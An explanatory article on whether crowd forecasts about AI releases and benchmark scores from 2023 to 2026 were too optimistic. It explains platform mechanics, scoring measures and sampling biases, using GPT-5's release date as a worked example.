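# Did forecasting platforms expect too much of AI? Questions from 2023 to 2026 that resolved later or lower than the crowd predicted

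## How forecasting platforms ask and settle questions about AI

Forecasting platforms are websites that combine many people's estimates of the chance of a future event into one public number. The best known are Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi. Since 2023 their users have answered questions about when companies would release new AI models, how the models would score on standard tests and what they would be able to do. Enough of those questions have now been settled to check whether the crowds expected AI to progress faster than it did.

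Most other forecasts about AI can't be checked this way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do most economically valuable work as well as people can) are mostly for the 2030s or later, so nobody can grade them yet. A forecast of whether a company will release a particular model by June is less important, but it can be graded in June.

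### From many opinions to one number

Metaculus users enter probabilities rather than place bets. The site publishes the median (the middle value) of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and calls it the community prediction. In the site's worked example, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins the next day at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey later withdraws, which lowers it to 50%. The community prediction has fallen by 20 points although nobody has changed their mind. A snapshot, meaning the crowd's forecast on one stated day, therefore partly reflects who was taking part that day.

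Metaculus forecasters mostly stake their reputations. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists leaderboards, medals and some tournament prizes as the rewards. Forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. By the arithmetic in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect about 28 points for saying 80% and about 21 for saying 90%, because confident wrong forecasts lose so many points.

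The other three platforms are prediction markets. Their users buy and sell shares that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and observers read the price as a probability. A trader who thinks an event is 60% likely and sees a price of 0.50 expects to gain 0.10 per share by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up.

Manifold users bet with mana, a play money that nobody can convert to cash. New users get 1,000 mana free, and anyone can open a market on anything. When no other user will take the opposite side of a trade, an automated market maker does. This program always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. In a market with little mana behind it, a single bet can move the price a lot, so a Manifold price with a dozen traders is much weaker evidence than one with a thousand.

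Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money. Polymarket's traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and the site displays the midpoint between the best offers. If the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, it shows 37%. A trader who thinks the probability is 39% has no reason to accept either offer, so the displayed price can differ from an informed trader's estimate by a couple of points without anyone correcting it. When the gap between the offers exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket shows the price of the last trade instead. Kalshi pairs buyers in a similar way. In the example from Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, one user pays 60 cents for YES, another pays 40 cents for NO, and the winner collects the dollar.

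Real-money platforms do not necessarily attract much trading on AI. Dan Schwarz, a former Metaculus executive who now runs a company selling AI forecasts, reported in Asterisk (2026) that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading. Schwarz found only dozens of markets tracking AI, with $25 million traded on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with heavier trading were more accurate, but Schwarz found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Schwarz could not say whether real-money markets are more accurate than Manifold or Metaculus, because the platforms share too few questions.

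### Four forms of question

Suppose an invented company, Northmoor, is preparing a model called Tern 4. A platform could put the matter to its users in any of these ways:

- A yes-or-no question with a deadline: "Will Northmoor release Tern 4 before July 1, 2027?" The crowd gives one probability, say 60%. The answer can turn out to be YES on any day, but NO only when the deadline passes. If Tern 4 comes out on July 2, the question settles NO, just as it would if Northmoor had abandoned the project.
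- A date ladder, which repeats that question for several deadlines. The crowd might give 20% for before April 1, 60% for before July 1 and 85% for before October 1. Subtracting neighbouring rungs puts 40% on April to June, 25% on July to September, and 15% on later or never.
- A full distribution over dates: "When will Northmoor release Tern 4?" Each forecaster draws a curve that spreads 100% across the calendar, and can leave some of it beyond the last date shown if the range is open-ended. The crowd's median might be June 10.
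- A numeric score: "What percentage will Tern 4 score on the Harrow Reasoning Test?" Forecasters again draw a curve, this time over the numbers from 0 to 100, and the median might be 72.

Real ladders are messier than the invented one. In May 2026, Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* gave a 6% chance that the AI company Anthropic would release a model called Claude 5 by May 31, 18% by June 30 and 81% by September 30. Most of the probability, 63 points, therefore fell between July and September. But traders had put $415,535 through the May question and only $17,762 through the September one, so the most informative price about the expected date had the least trading. For OpenAI's model GPT-5, Polymarket also roughly approximated a curve by listing individual days in August 2025 as separate questions.

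A yes-or-no question gives only a signed error, the forecast minus the outcome, while a probability curve also shows how much probability the crowd put on faster progress than occurred (the outcome position). For both types, outcomes are "below expectations" if they came later or lower, or were NO more often, than the forecast snapshot implied.

### Who decides what happened

Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and only its administrators can apply them. Instead of giving an answer, administrators can mark a question "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, or "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that failed. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts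 Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

Kalshi also decides outcomes itself, by applying each contract's terms to information from a source named in advance, according to its *Market Outcomes*. On Manifold, the person who created the market settles it, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to dispute it. If someone disputes a second proposal too, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* in January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander explained that voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority, and the true answer is usually the easiest one to converge on.

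Disputes mostly come from wording, and with AI models the usual problem is what counts as a release. Polymarket's rules for GPT-5 required the model to be open to the general public by July 31, 2025. An open beta or an open waiting list counted, but a closed beta did not. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) had the same deadline, but its single sentence of rules required only that OpenAI "officially release" the model. A launch to a few paying customers could have settled that market YES and Polymarket's NO.

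A question that names an unreleased model also has to allow for a change of name. In March 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, and traders began betting on when the public would get it. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, private access did not count, but the same model under a different name did, provided that Anthropic or credible reporting confirmed the match. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Polymarket described as "also known as" Claude Mythos, and the price of a Mythos release by that date went to 100% YES. Without the rule on names, traders who had correctly predicted the model and the date could have lost their bets. On Manifold, where a market used the name "Claude Fable", one trader betting on YES gave a launch under another name as a reason to reconsider. Anthropic suspended access to the model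 on June 12, after a directive from the US government, but a later suspension does not change the answer to a question about the release date.

Some rules can turn fast progress into a NO. Polymarket's market on the release of GPT-5.6 counted GPT-5.7 but not GPT-6, so it would have settled NO if OpenAI had skipped straight to GPT-6. A NO on a question about a model's score doesn't necessarily mean the score was disappointing, either. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* question about a first score on a coding leaderboard settles NO if no qualifying model appears by the end of 2026, or if the leaderboard stays offline for a week after the model's debut.

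Two platforms can also settle the same event differently. At the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage but did not audibly sing. The law firm Steptoe recounts that Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively. A market can also settle before a figure is revised. Alexander describes a Kalshi market on the Oscars audience that settled on the first figure in the *New York Times* and stayed settled after the paper published a higher one. The same could happen with a test score that a company later corrects.

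### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a crowd gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them happen, its 70% forecasts are well calibrated.

That is a weaker compliment than it sounds. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve YES. Someone who answered 30% to every one of them would be nearly perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody. The Brier score rewards forecasts that also separate what happens from what does not. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, with 1 for YES and 0 for NO, averaged over questions. Take a forecast of 80% on an event that happens and one of 60% on an event that does not:

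(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

Brier score = (0.04 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.20

Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25, and always answering 30% would earn about 0.21 on Metaculus. The community prediction does far better, scoring 0.084 across 568 Metaculus questions on a wide range of topics, as Spiro (2026) calculated in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. These scores depend heavily on when the forecast is recorded, because forecasting gets easier as the answer becomes clearer. Schwarz therefore measured market accuracy at 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

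Neither measure, applied to a whole platform, shows whether its users expect too much of AI. Squaring the error removes its direction, so a forecast of 70% on something that doesn't happen scores 0.49, the same as a forecast of 30% on something that does. A platform can also be well calibrated across elections, epidemics and wars while its forecasts on AI questions, a small part of the total, are consistently too high.

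### Whether the misses lean one way

Every crowd that gives honest probabilities will sometimes be wrong. The question here is whether crowds expected too much AI progress more often than too little.

A list of AI milestones that the crowd expected but that did not happen cannot show whether forecasters expected too much, because even a perfectly calibrated crowd produces such misses. Suppose that crowd gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred milestones and a 30% chance to each of a hundred others. Thirty of the first group will fail to happen, and thirty of the second group will happen. The average signed error over all two hundred questions is zero, but a writer could make forecasters seem to overestimate or underestimate AI by reporting only one set of thirty. Testing for a bias requires counting both hits and misses at each level of confidence and comparing the share of hits with the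 probability the crowd gave.

Counting NO answers doesn't show that the crowd expected too much of AI either. If about 70% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve NO, we should expect many AI questions to resolve NO too. They are evidence of excessive hope only if fewer resolved YES than the crowd's earlier probabilities implied. Even then, the cause might have nothing to do with AI, since market prices for YES could be too high on every subject (a YES tilt).

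As Bosse and colleagues point out, it also takes many outcomes to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If a crowd says 70% and the events happen 60% of the time, the ten-point gap over a hundred independent questions is only about twice the typical chance variation. AI questions are also rarely independent. When a company delays a model by two months, several questions with different deadlines for its release can all resolve No, as can the matching questions on other platforms. A dozen such misses are closer to one independent error than to twelve.

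## Measuring a miss, with GPT-5's release date as the example

The size of a miss depends on which day's forecast is compared with the outcome. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Forecasters had been predicting the date since March 15, 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, and copies of their forecasts survive from many days in between. Depending on the day, the crowd's predicted date was far too early, almost exactly right or slightly too late.

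### Signed error and outcome position

The signed error (forecast minus outcome) applies only to yes-or-no questions on which YES means more progress. A forecast of 70% has a signed error of +0.70 if the event doesn't happen and −0.30 if it does. A positive average over many questions means that the crowd expected too much. A single positive error is little evidence of that, because the sign depends only on the outcome. Even someone who gives a milestone only a 2% chance has an error of +0.02 if it is never reached.

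The outcome position measures a miss for both dates and scores. It is the share of the crowd's probability on days before the actual date, or on scores above the actual score.

Take the invented model Tern 4, with 60% on a release before July 1 and 85% before October 1. Suppose Northmoor releases it on August 15, which is 45 days into a 92-day quarter. If we spread the quarter's 25 points evenly over its days, then:

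outcome position = 60 + 25 × (45 ÷ 92) ≈ 72%

The crowd had put 72% of its probability on earlier dates, so GPT-5 came out later than the crowd expected. If the crowd put 30% on test scores above 75 and Tern 4 scored exactly 75, the outcome position would be 30%, and the model would have scored above the crowd's median.

An outcome position of 50% means the crowd's median was exactly right, but even a well-calibrated crowd will not get 50% every time. Over many independent questions, its outcome positions should spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a quarter above 75%. A surplus of high positions would be evidence that the crowd expected too much.

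Outcome position measures surprise rather than delay. A model released a week late can have a position of 98% if the crowd was nearly certain of a particular Tuesday, while one released a year after the median might have a position of only 60% if the crowd had spread its forecast over a decade. It helps to report the delay too, as the number of days between the crowd's median date and the actual one.

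### December 2023: about eleven months too early

In December 2023, Manifold traders gave a 62% chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025. On Metaculus, the median forecast for its announcement was September 2024. A second Metaculus aggregate, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records, also pointed to a date before 2025, and a new Kalshi market had similar odds.

The signed error of the Manifold price is +0.62. The outcome position is at least 62%, because traders put at least that much probability on dates before the actual release. The Metaculus median was about eleven months too early.

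Anyone extrapolating from the earlier GPT models would have expected a longer wait. GPT-2 came 8 months after GPT-1, GPT-3 came 15 months after that, and GPT-4 came nearly 34 months after GPT-3. GPT-5 would have arrived at the end of 2025 if it took as long as GPT-4, or at the beginning of 2029 if the gap roughly doubled again.

The actual gap was just under 29 months, so the equal-gap estimate was about five months too late, a smaller miss than the crowd's. This is weak evidence for preferring extrapolation, because in December 2023 there were only three gaps to go on, and they had been doubling. Extending that pattern would have given a date more than three years too late. Forecasters were right to expect a shorter gap than doubling implied, but the gap they expected was too short.

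The median does not show how much probability the crowd gave to a release as late as August 2025. Two conditional questions on Metaculus give a rough idea. A conditional question asks for a forecast assuming that another question resolves a particular way, so these are not direct forecasts of GPT-5's release date.

- One linked the date to whether a deepfake attempt would make major news in 2023. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of GPT-5 by May 18, 2024, 50% by August 25, 2024 and 75% by February 10, 2025, and left 6.3% for after May 15, 2026. GPT-5 came later than the 75% date. Spreading the remaining probability evenly up to May 2026 gives an outcome position of about 82%.
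- The other linked it to whether a member of the US Congress would introduce legislation limiting large language models before 2024. Here Metaculus users put the 25% date at August 8, 2024 and the median at November 17, 2025, with 35.9% beyond May 2026. By this forecast GPT-5 was three months early, with an outcome position of about 45%.

The deepfake version is a better guide to what the crowd thought than the legislation version. News about deepfakes had little to do with OpenAI's schedule, and the median for that version is within weeks of the plain version's. Legislation might have slowed the company down, which gave forecasters a reason to choose later dates.

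### September and November 2024: reading a median off a ladder

On September 20, 2024, traders in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* gave these chances:

| Release before | Probability |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2% |
| November 2024 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 16% |
| January 2025 | 23% |
| February 2025 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 62% |

The probability passes 50% at some point in February. Finding the day takes an assumption about how the 19 points between the last two rungs spread over the month, and the simplest is that every day gets the same share:

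(50 − 43) ÷ (62 − 43) × 28 days ≈ 10 days

The median falls ten days into February, on about February 11, 2025. GPT-5 came out 177 days later, a delay of nearly six months. The even spread is surely not exactly right, because companies don't choose launch days at random. But the median would stay in February under any other assumption, so the delay was between five and a little over six months.

All six questions in the ladder resolved NO, with an average signed error of +0.25. This average counts one late model six times, and it would have been different with more or fewer questions.

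Ten weeks later the traders were much less hopeful. On November 29, Manifold showed 11% for a release before January, 21% before February and 28% before March. The March figure had fallen by 34 points since September. This ladder doesn't give a median because its probabilities never reach 50%, and extrapolating to later dates would be guesswork. The outcome position was at least 28%, but we can't tell from that whether these traders expected GPT-5 too early or too late.

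### GPT-4.5 and the model that lost its name

OpenAI released a large new model within weeks of the September median, but under a different name. Techzine's *Too little data in the world to fuel GPT-5*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2024, describes Orion as the internal code name for GPT-5. OpenAI had been developing it for more than 18 months, and its partner Microsoft had expected it around mid-2024.

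On February 12, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5 and that GPT-5 would follow as a system combining several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3. Asked when the two would come out, he answered "weeks / months" (Willison, 2025). GPT-4.5 came out on February 27.

The September 2024 median should count as six months early, although it would have been only about two weeks early if OpenAI had released Orion as GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports, citing two former OpenAI employees, that the company originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement over GPT-4 that the company wanted. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but Altman also warned at the launch that GPT-4.5 would not "crush benchmarks". If this account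 is right, traders expected a model good enough to be called GPT-5 by about February, and OpenAI didn't have one.

The rules of the Manifold ladder support the same answer. A model under another name counted only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had expected to be called GPT-5, but Altman had just promised a separate GPT-5. The release also had to be free or reasonably priced, for example through the ordinary Plus subscription. On February 27, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use GPT-4.5, and other users had to wait until the following week. Orion might therefore have missed the rung for a release before March even if OpenAI had named it GPT-5.

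Traders did not expect the change of name. In January 2025, the related odds listed with Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a model with a name containing the string "GPT-4b"* included a 23% chance that OpenAI would release a model unquestionably called GPT-4.5 by the middle of the year. OpenAI released one the next month, so the signed error is 0.23 − 1 = −0.77. If Kahn's sources are right, a YES here meant that the intended GPT-5 had fallen short, so this large negative error does not show that traders underestimated AI progress. This is why the definition of signed error covers only questions on which YES means more progress, and someone has to read each question to decide whether it qualifies.

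### Announced, finished or released

The GPT-5 markets also differed in what OpenAI had to do for them to resolve Yes. A Manifold user compared two of the 2024 markets in *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* Kalshi's contract required OpenAI to announce that it had created a model named GPT-5, and excluded a "spiritual successor" to GPT-4 with any other name. Polymarket's required an official announcement that the model was complete, and accepted another name if the model followed GPT-4 as GPT-4 had followed GPT-3. Neither contract required the model to be available outside OpenAI.

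Other versions required access for the general public, including the Polymarket contract copied in Struct's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 in 2024?* Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* had stricter rules. Any consumer willing to pay had to be able to use the model in at least four of nine listed countries, and a smaller version released before the full one did not count.

OpenAI announced GPT-5 and began giving it to free and paying users on the same day, according to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), so none of this affected the date. The wording could still have affected the forecasts, since OpenAI might have announced the model weeks before releasing it. A crowd that took this possibility seriously would have predicted an earlier announcement.

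Metaculus ran both versions of the question, one on the announcement and one on public access. The final median was August 14 for *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), which had 1,229 forecasters, and August 12 for *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), which had 113. Together, these medians put public access two days before the announcement, which is impossible. The gap probably comes from who took part and how recently they had updated, so differences of a few days between these snapshots don't mean much.

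### April to August 2025: almost right, then slightly late

On April 13, 2025, traders in the Manifold series with the strict release rules gave 46% for a release before August and 70% before September. The same arithmetic as before puts the median about five days into August:

(50 − 46) ÷ (70 − 46) × 31 days ≈ 5 days

That puts the forecast at August 6, one day before the release. The outcome position was 51%. It is hard to do better nearly four months ahead, although some luck must have been involved.

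A ladder that runs past the release date also connects the two measures. If a hundred forecasters each named one month, in the proportions given by the prices, each would add one point to the total signed error for every month they were too early and subtract one for every month they were too late. In the April series, the rungs from May to August had errors of +1, +10, +31 and +46 points, and those from September to February had −30, −16, −10, −9, −9 and −5. These add up to +9 points, so the crowd's average expected month was less than a tenth of a month earlier than the actual one. The September 2024 ladder stopped before the release, so its errors all had to be positive and could not cancel out.

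Other Manifold traders were less accurate in the same week. On April 11, Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?*, which let users bet on the exact month, had 29% on May and 19% on June. Adding up the months gives a median of about June 20, nearly seven weeks too early, and an outcome position of about 74%. The market had only 38 traders, and its prices still left almost 3% on months that were already over. On April 17, a ladder on Manifold's *AI Forecasts* page, apparently for GPT-5, had 51% before August, which implies a median of July 31. Two of the three medians were within about a week of the actual release date, but someone could still cite the third as evidence that forecasters were too hopeful in April 2025.

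By summer the crowd had become slightly too cautious. On July 12, Manifold's ladder from the previous September, which now had later dates and 599 traders, put the chance of release at 24% before August and 75% before September. Its median was August 16, nine days after the actual release, which fell at the 34th percentile of the forecast.

A day later, traders in a separate Manifold market gave a 19% chance of a launch by July 31. That market settled NO, for a signed error of +0.19. The two markets had almost the same forecast one day apart, but their errors have opposite signs. The yes-or-no market's deadline was a week before the release, so its result shows only that GPT-5 was not out by then.

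In the week of the release, Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported a Polymarket price of 75% for a release by August 10, after press leaks and public hints from Altman. The final Metaculus forecast for the announcement had a median of August 14, a week after the actual date. It put a quarter of the probability before July 30 and a quarter after September 12. Interpolating between July 30 and August 14 gives an outcome position of about 38%.

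### Choosing which day counts

| Forecast | Crowd's median | Actual release | Outcome position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Metaculus | September 2024 | about 11 months later | above 50% |
| September 20, 2024, Manifold | February 11, 2025 | about 6 months later | above 62% |
| November 29, 2024, Manifold | after March 1, 2025 | unclear | above 28% |
| April 11, 2025, Manifold | June 20, 2025 | 7 weeks later | 74% |
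| April 13, 2025, Manifold | August 6, 2025 | 1 day later | 51% |
| July 12, 2025, Manifold | August 16, 2025 | 9 days earlier | 34% |
| At closing, Metaculus | August 14, 2025 | 1 week earlier | 38% |

The verdict on a forecast depends on which row an analyst picks, and there is no standard rule for picking one. Calibration City, a website that compares the platforms' accuracy, lets visitors choose between the price at one point and an average over time, according to its funding page on Manifund. Manifold measures its own accuracy on a sample of 90,000 trades, which gives more weight to periods of heavy trading.

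The closing forecast is the worst choice for a question about a date. If every forecaster keeps updating, none has any probability left on earlier days by the moment of release, so the outcome position is close to 0%. The crowd then appears to have underestimated AI, even if it spent the previous two years expecting the model any week. Metaculus's final figure was as high as 38% only because forecasts there stand until forecasters change them, and many people had left probability on days that had already passed. On yes-or-no questions, the closing forecast is merely uninformative. The last forecast in Metaculus's *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) was 99.9%, for a signed error of −0.001.

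An average over the whole time a question is open uses far more information. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* explains the averaged Brier score as the score to expect at a random moment while the question was open. The problem is that a question closes sooner when the event happens early. For example, an event might have a 50% chance of happening at the end of the first month and no chance of happening at any other time. A perfectly calibrated crowd would predict 50% during the first month and, if the event didn't happen, 0% during the second.

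- If the event happens, the question lasts one month and the average signed error is −0.50.
- If it doesn't, the question lasts two months and the average is (0.50 + 0) ÷ 2 = +0.25.

Over many such questions the errors average −0.125, so a crowd that made no mistakes appears to expect too little. We can correct this by averaging the error over the question's planned life and counting it as zero after the question resolves. The average in the first case then becomes −0.25, which cancels the error in the second.

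Metaculus does the same with its own scores. Its main GPT-5 question was scheduled to run for 1,156 days, and the 280 days after the release counted as zero. The community prediction's average score was 7.0 out of a maximum of 183, only a little better than the 0 a forecaster would get for spreading probability evenly over the whole range. Like the Brier score, this score doesn't show whether the crowd's predicted dates were too early or too late.

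Taking a snapshot of the forecasts at a fixed time before the deadline makes questions easier to compare, because every forecast is made equally far ahead. The deadline has to be the scheduled one, because nobody could have known on May 9, 2025, that GPT-5 would come out ninety days later. But this method excludes questions that resolve before the snapshot because AI moved quickly. The Metaculus question about an announcement in 2025, for example, was due to close on November 29, and ninety days before that was August 31, when GPT-5 had already been out for three weeks.

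A snapshot soon after opening avoids this problem. Almost every question has one, and its date cannot depend on the outcome. When Metaculus scores forecasts at a single moment, it normally uses the time when it first shows the community prediction. For the main GPT-5 question, that was one day after opening. But early forecasts are often poor. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, Expertium compared prices with outcomes across Manifold's settled yes-or-no markets. Prices exceeded the share of YES outcomes by about 8 percentage points three days after opening, 6 at the midpoint and 1 three days before settlement.

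Those figures need some caution because Expertium filtered the markets by their final number of traders and actual lifespan, which nobody knew when the early forecasts were made. Expertium accepted this objection from a reader and decided to take the post down. The midpoint has the same problem, since it depends on when the market settled. Still, the drop from 8 points to 1 suggests that opening prices and late prices could produce different estimates of bias for the same markets.

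The best protection against picking a forecast to suit the conclusion is to set the selection rule before looking at any outcomes and to base it only on dates written into the question. The best main choice is a forecast from shortly after the question opens, once a reasonable number of people have joined, because this includes questions that resolve quickly. A second forecast, taken at a fixed time before the scheduled deadline, can show whether the result depends on how far ahead people were predicting. Where only scattered copies of a forecast survive, using the earliest usable copy is cruder, but it still prevents the person writing up the results from choosing. For the plain forecasts of GPT-5's release date collected here, this rule gives the copy from December 2023, which counts as one overestimate of AI progress because it predicted the release about eleven months too early.

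## Choosing questions so that the sample does not decide the answer

People remember GPT-5's delay partly because so many forecasters expected the model sooner. A fair test needs questions chosen without regard to how they turned out. Even without deliberate cherry-picking, a sample of resolved questions can still be skewed toward early events, because questions about those events resolve sooner.

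### Early events get counted first

Suppose a platform posts a hundred independent questions, each with a deadline two years away. Each event has a 25% chance of happening in the first year and a 25% chance of happening in the second, and the crowd correctly forecasts 50% for all of them. An analyst who downloads the resolved questions after one year will find about twenty-five, all resolved YES, because a question can't resolve NO until its deadline. In this sample, the crowd's correct forecasts will look far too low.

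Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, studied this distortion by simulating 100,000 events, each with a random date and a random deadline. A perfect forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would beat its deadline. Lehmann graded the forecasts at ten points along the timeline, each time using only the outcomes known by then. The probabilities looked too low at the first nine points and matched the outcomes only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

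The same thing happens in real data. Lehmann took 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had settled by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had resolved early, with scheduled resolution dates after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of YES outcomes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The shift is small, but it came from 1.7% of the questions. A collection of long-range AI questions could easily contain a much larger share of questions that resolved early.

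For AI, this bias usually makes crowds look as if they expected too little progress, so it can hide a real tendency to expect too much. The bias runs the other way when an event can be ruled out early but not confirmed early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. By 2025, it could only have resolved NO, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a question about whether one company's model will stay at the top of a leaderboard all year can resolve NO early, but can resolve YES only when the year ends.

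### Two remedies

The simple remedy is to drop every question whose scheduled date is still in the future, even if the answer is already known. Paleka and colleagues propose a slightly stricter rule, which keeps a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the day of the evaluation. Metaculus's main GPT-5 question had a scheduled date of May 15, 2026. A study carried out in autumn 2025 should therefore have left it out, even though OpenAI had settled it in August, but a study carried out now can include it.

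The date has to come from the question's wording. Metaculus warns that the resolution date in its system is often approximate, and Manifold overwrites a market's closing date when the market resolves early.

This filter discards a lot of information about long-range questions. Where forecasters gave a full probability distribution over dates, it is better to compare the probability the crowd had put on the event happening by today with whether it has happened, a method Lehmann also prefers. This turns each date question into a yes-or-no question with today as its deadline, so questions that are still open count alongside the settled ones.

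Here is how that works for six invented AI milestones, with January 1, 2027 as "today" and forecasts from soon after each question opened:

| Milestone | Crowd's median date | Probability of happening by today | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2026 | 90% | still pending |
| B | June 2026 | 75% | still pending |
| C | October 2026 | 60% | August 2026 |
| D | February 2027 | 45% | still pending |
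| E | 2028 | 20% | November 2026 |
| F | 2030 | 10% | still pending |

Both of the settled questions came earlier than the crowd's median. Someone who looked only at those would conclude that the crowd underestimated AI. But the probabilities add up to:

0.90 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 3.0

The crowd expected three of the six milestones to have happened by now, and two have. If the milestones are independent, that count would typically vary by about one by chance, so six questions are far too few to show a bias in either direction. They do show that "two out of two came early" was an artefact of counting only the milestones that had already happened.

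### What a 2021 study found

In July 2021, an analyst ran this check on all 259 AI questions that Metaculus then had, using the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life.

Of the 41 questions that asked for a date, only seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved early, and five of those six came before even the date by which the crowd had given them a 25% chance. That looks like strong evidence that Metaculus users expected AI to progress too slowly. Counting all 41 questions gives a different picture:

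| Crowd's probability of happening by July 2021 | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The study had only these bands, but they are enough for a lower bound. On the eleven questions in the top three rows, the crowd expected at least this many events:

5 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.25 = 5.75

Four happened, or five if commenters were right that one of the pending events in the top row had occurred. We can learn very little from the bottom row, because thirty forecasts of "under 25%" could imply anywhere from zero to 7.5 expected events. Overall, no evidence remains that the crowd was too cautious, and there is only a slight hint that it was too hopeful.

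Of the 16 numeric questions with a clear direction, eight resolved on the side of faster progress and eight on the side of slower progress. Forecasters were much too sure of their numbers. Only two results fell in the middle half of the crowd's range, where a calibrated crowd would have had about eight. Both were for questions about how many papers researchers would publish, which seems easier to extrapolate than most things in AI.

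The crowd's forecasts on the yes-or-no questions leaned optimistic. On 41 of these questions, the forecasts implied about 17.5 YES answers, but there were 11, for an average signed error of +0.16. If the forecast probabilities were right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer YES answers would occur about 2.5% of the time. The questions were surely not independent, so the real figure is higher. The analyst didn't filter these questions by scheduled date, which could have let in extra early YES answers. Those would have made the crowd look too cautious, so the missing filter can't explain the result.

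Some questions also resolved NO for reasons that had little to do with how hard the task was. In one case nobody seemed to have tried, and in another a team met the technical standard but had not made the journal submission that the rules required. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) later described the study's evidence of a bias towards faster progress as weak and inconclusive, which seems right for a sample of 64 resolved questions.

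A similar lean appears outside AI. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, applied the scheduled-date filter to Metaculus questions on all subjects. On 798 questions about events that could happen on any day before a deadline, the average forecast was 37% and 25.8% of the events happened, a gap of about 11 points. On 775 questions with a fixed date, such as elections, the average forecast was 38% and 30.8% of the events happened, a gap of about 7 points. Hoga and Lehmann think impatience explains much of the difference between the gaps, because a forecaster who bets on an early event can collect the credit early, while one who bets against it has to wait for the deadline.

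Nearly every question about an AI release is an any-day question, so a sample of them should be compared with any-day questions about other subjects, not with elections. Hoga and Lehmann also warn against sorting questions by how quickly they resolved, because the quickest ones are mostly events that came sooner than expected. Sorting them this way would bring back the bias that the filter removed.

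### Memorable misses and quiet successes

Someone looking for inflated AI forecasts will find missed deadlines first, because they usually get more attention than deadlines that were met. Few people will remember Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?*, which had 19 traders and a price of 84%. The model came out in August, as the traders expected.

A list built from questions that resolved NO will make the crowd look too optimistic, however skilled it is. More generally, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that when evaluators look only at extreme outcomes, even the most skilful forecasts available look bad if the events are hard enough to predict. Selecting questions by their forecasts avoids this problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) therefore recommends grouping forecasts by predicted value, such as 60% to 70%, before averaging the outcomes in each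 group.

Searching the news for questions also biases the sample. As Paleka and colleagues point out, journalists tend to cover events that happen and rarely report that something unsurprisingly didn't. A list of AI milestones built from headlines will therefore contain too many launches, plus a few delays that were famous enough to get articles. There is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel out.

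### One delay, fifteen NOs

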